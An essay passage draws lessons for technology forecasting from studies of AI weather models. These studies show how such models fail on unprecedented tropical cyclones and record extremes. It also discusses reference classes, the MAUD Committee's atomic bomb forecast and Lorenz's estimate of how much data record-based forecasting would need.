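Weather forecasters normally have plenty of precedents. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that removed some of them. The team trained several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had the full record, another had no tropical storms of roughly Category 3 or above, and a third kept the strong storms but lost the same amount of data at random. The researchers then tested all three on 20 storms of about Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

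The two versions trained with strong storms predicted the new ones fairly well. The version trained without them did reasonably well for about a day, until the storms approached the greatest strength in its training data. After that, its forecast storms almost stopped strengthening. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

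All three versions predicted everyday global weather about equally well, so someone choosing between them on their past record could easily have picked the one that would fail. Choosing technology forecasters by their past record can have the same problem. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had outstanding records, but they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Most of their earlier successes had probably not tested whether they could foresee such a sudden change.

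Precedents from other places also helped. Versions trained without strong storms in the western Pacific, but with strong storms from other oceans, did much better on Pacific storms than the version trained without strong storms from anywhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure did not help, because they get their energy from a different process. This is only an analogy for how experts forecast, but it suggests choosing a reference class by how things work. For fusion power, a useful precedent might be another project that needed an unknown material, even if it had nothing to do with electricity.

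Physics-based models forecast unprecedented weather better than AI models do. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. The European centre's physics-based model beat all the AI models at almost every range, although most of the AI models did better on ordinary weather. The further an event went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. The study tested AI models that give a single forecast. Newer models may do better, but they are trained on much the same historical data.

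The equations of physics still apply in weather that nobody has seen before, and a good theory can likewise help a forecaster predict a technology that nobody has built. The MAUD Committee had no earlier atomic bombs to study, but it understood fission well enough to predict that one would work and to estimate when it would be ready to within about two years.

### Chaos and ignorance

Technology forecasts have no equivalent of the two-week limit, because their reliability depends on which problems are still unsolved as well as on how many years ahead they look. Weather forecasters know the rules but gradually lose track of the details, whereas technology forecasters are held back by not knowing a solution, which can change in a day. Rutherford saw no way to harness atomic energy, but less than three years after the discovery of fission, committees in Britain and the United States had produced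 good forecasts of the bomb.

Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past records alone, and one estimate was that this would take 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with about 40 years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that neural networks instead learn how the atmosphere changes over a short step, and can apply what they learn in one region to similar weather in another. They also avoid much of the rapid error growth that made the problem look hard. The estimate may have been reasonable for the old method, but it could not account for a method that nobody had invented.
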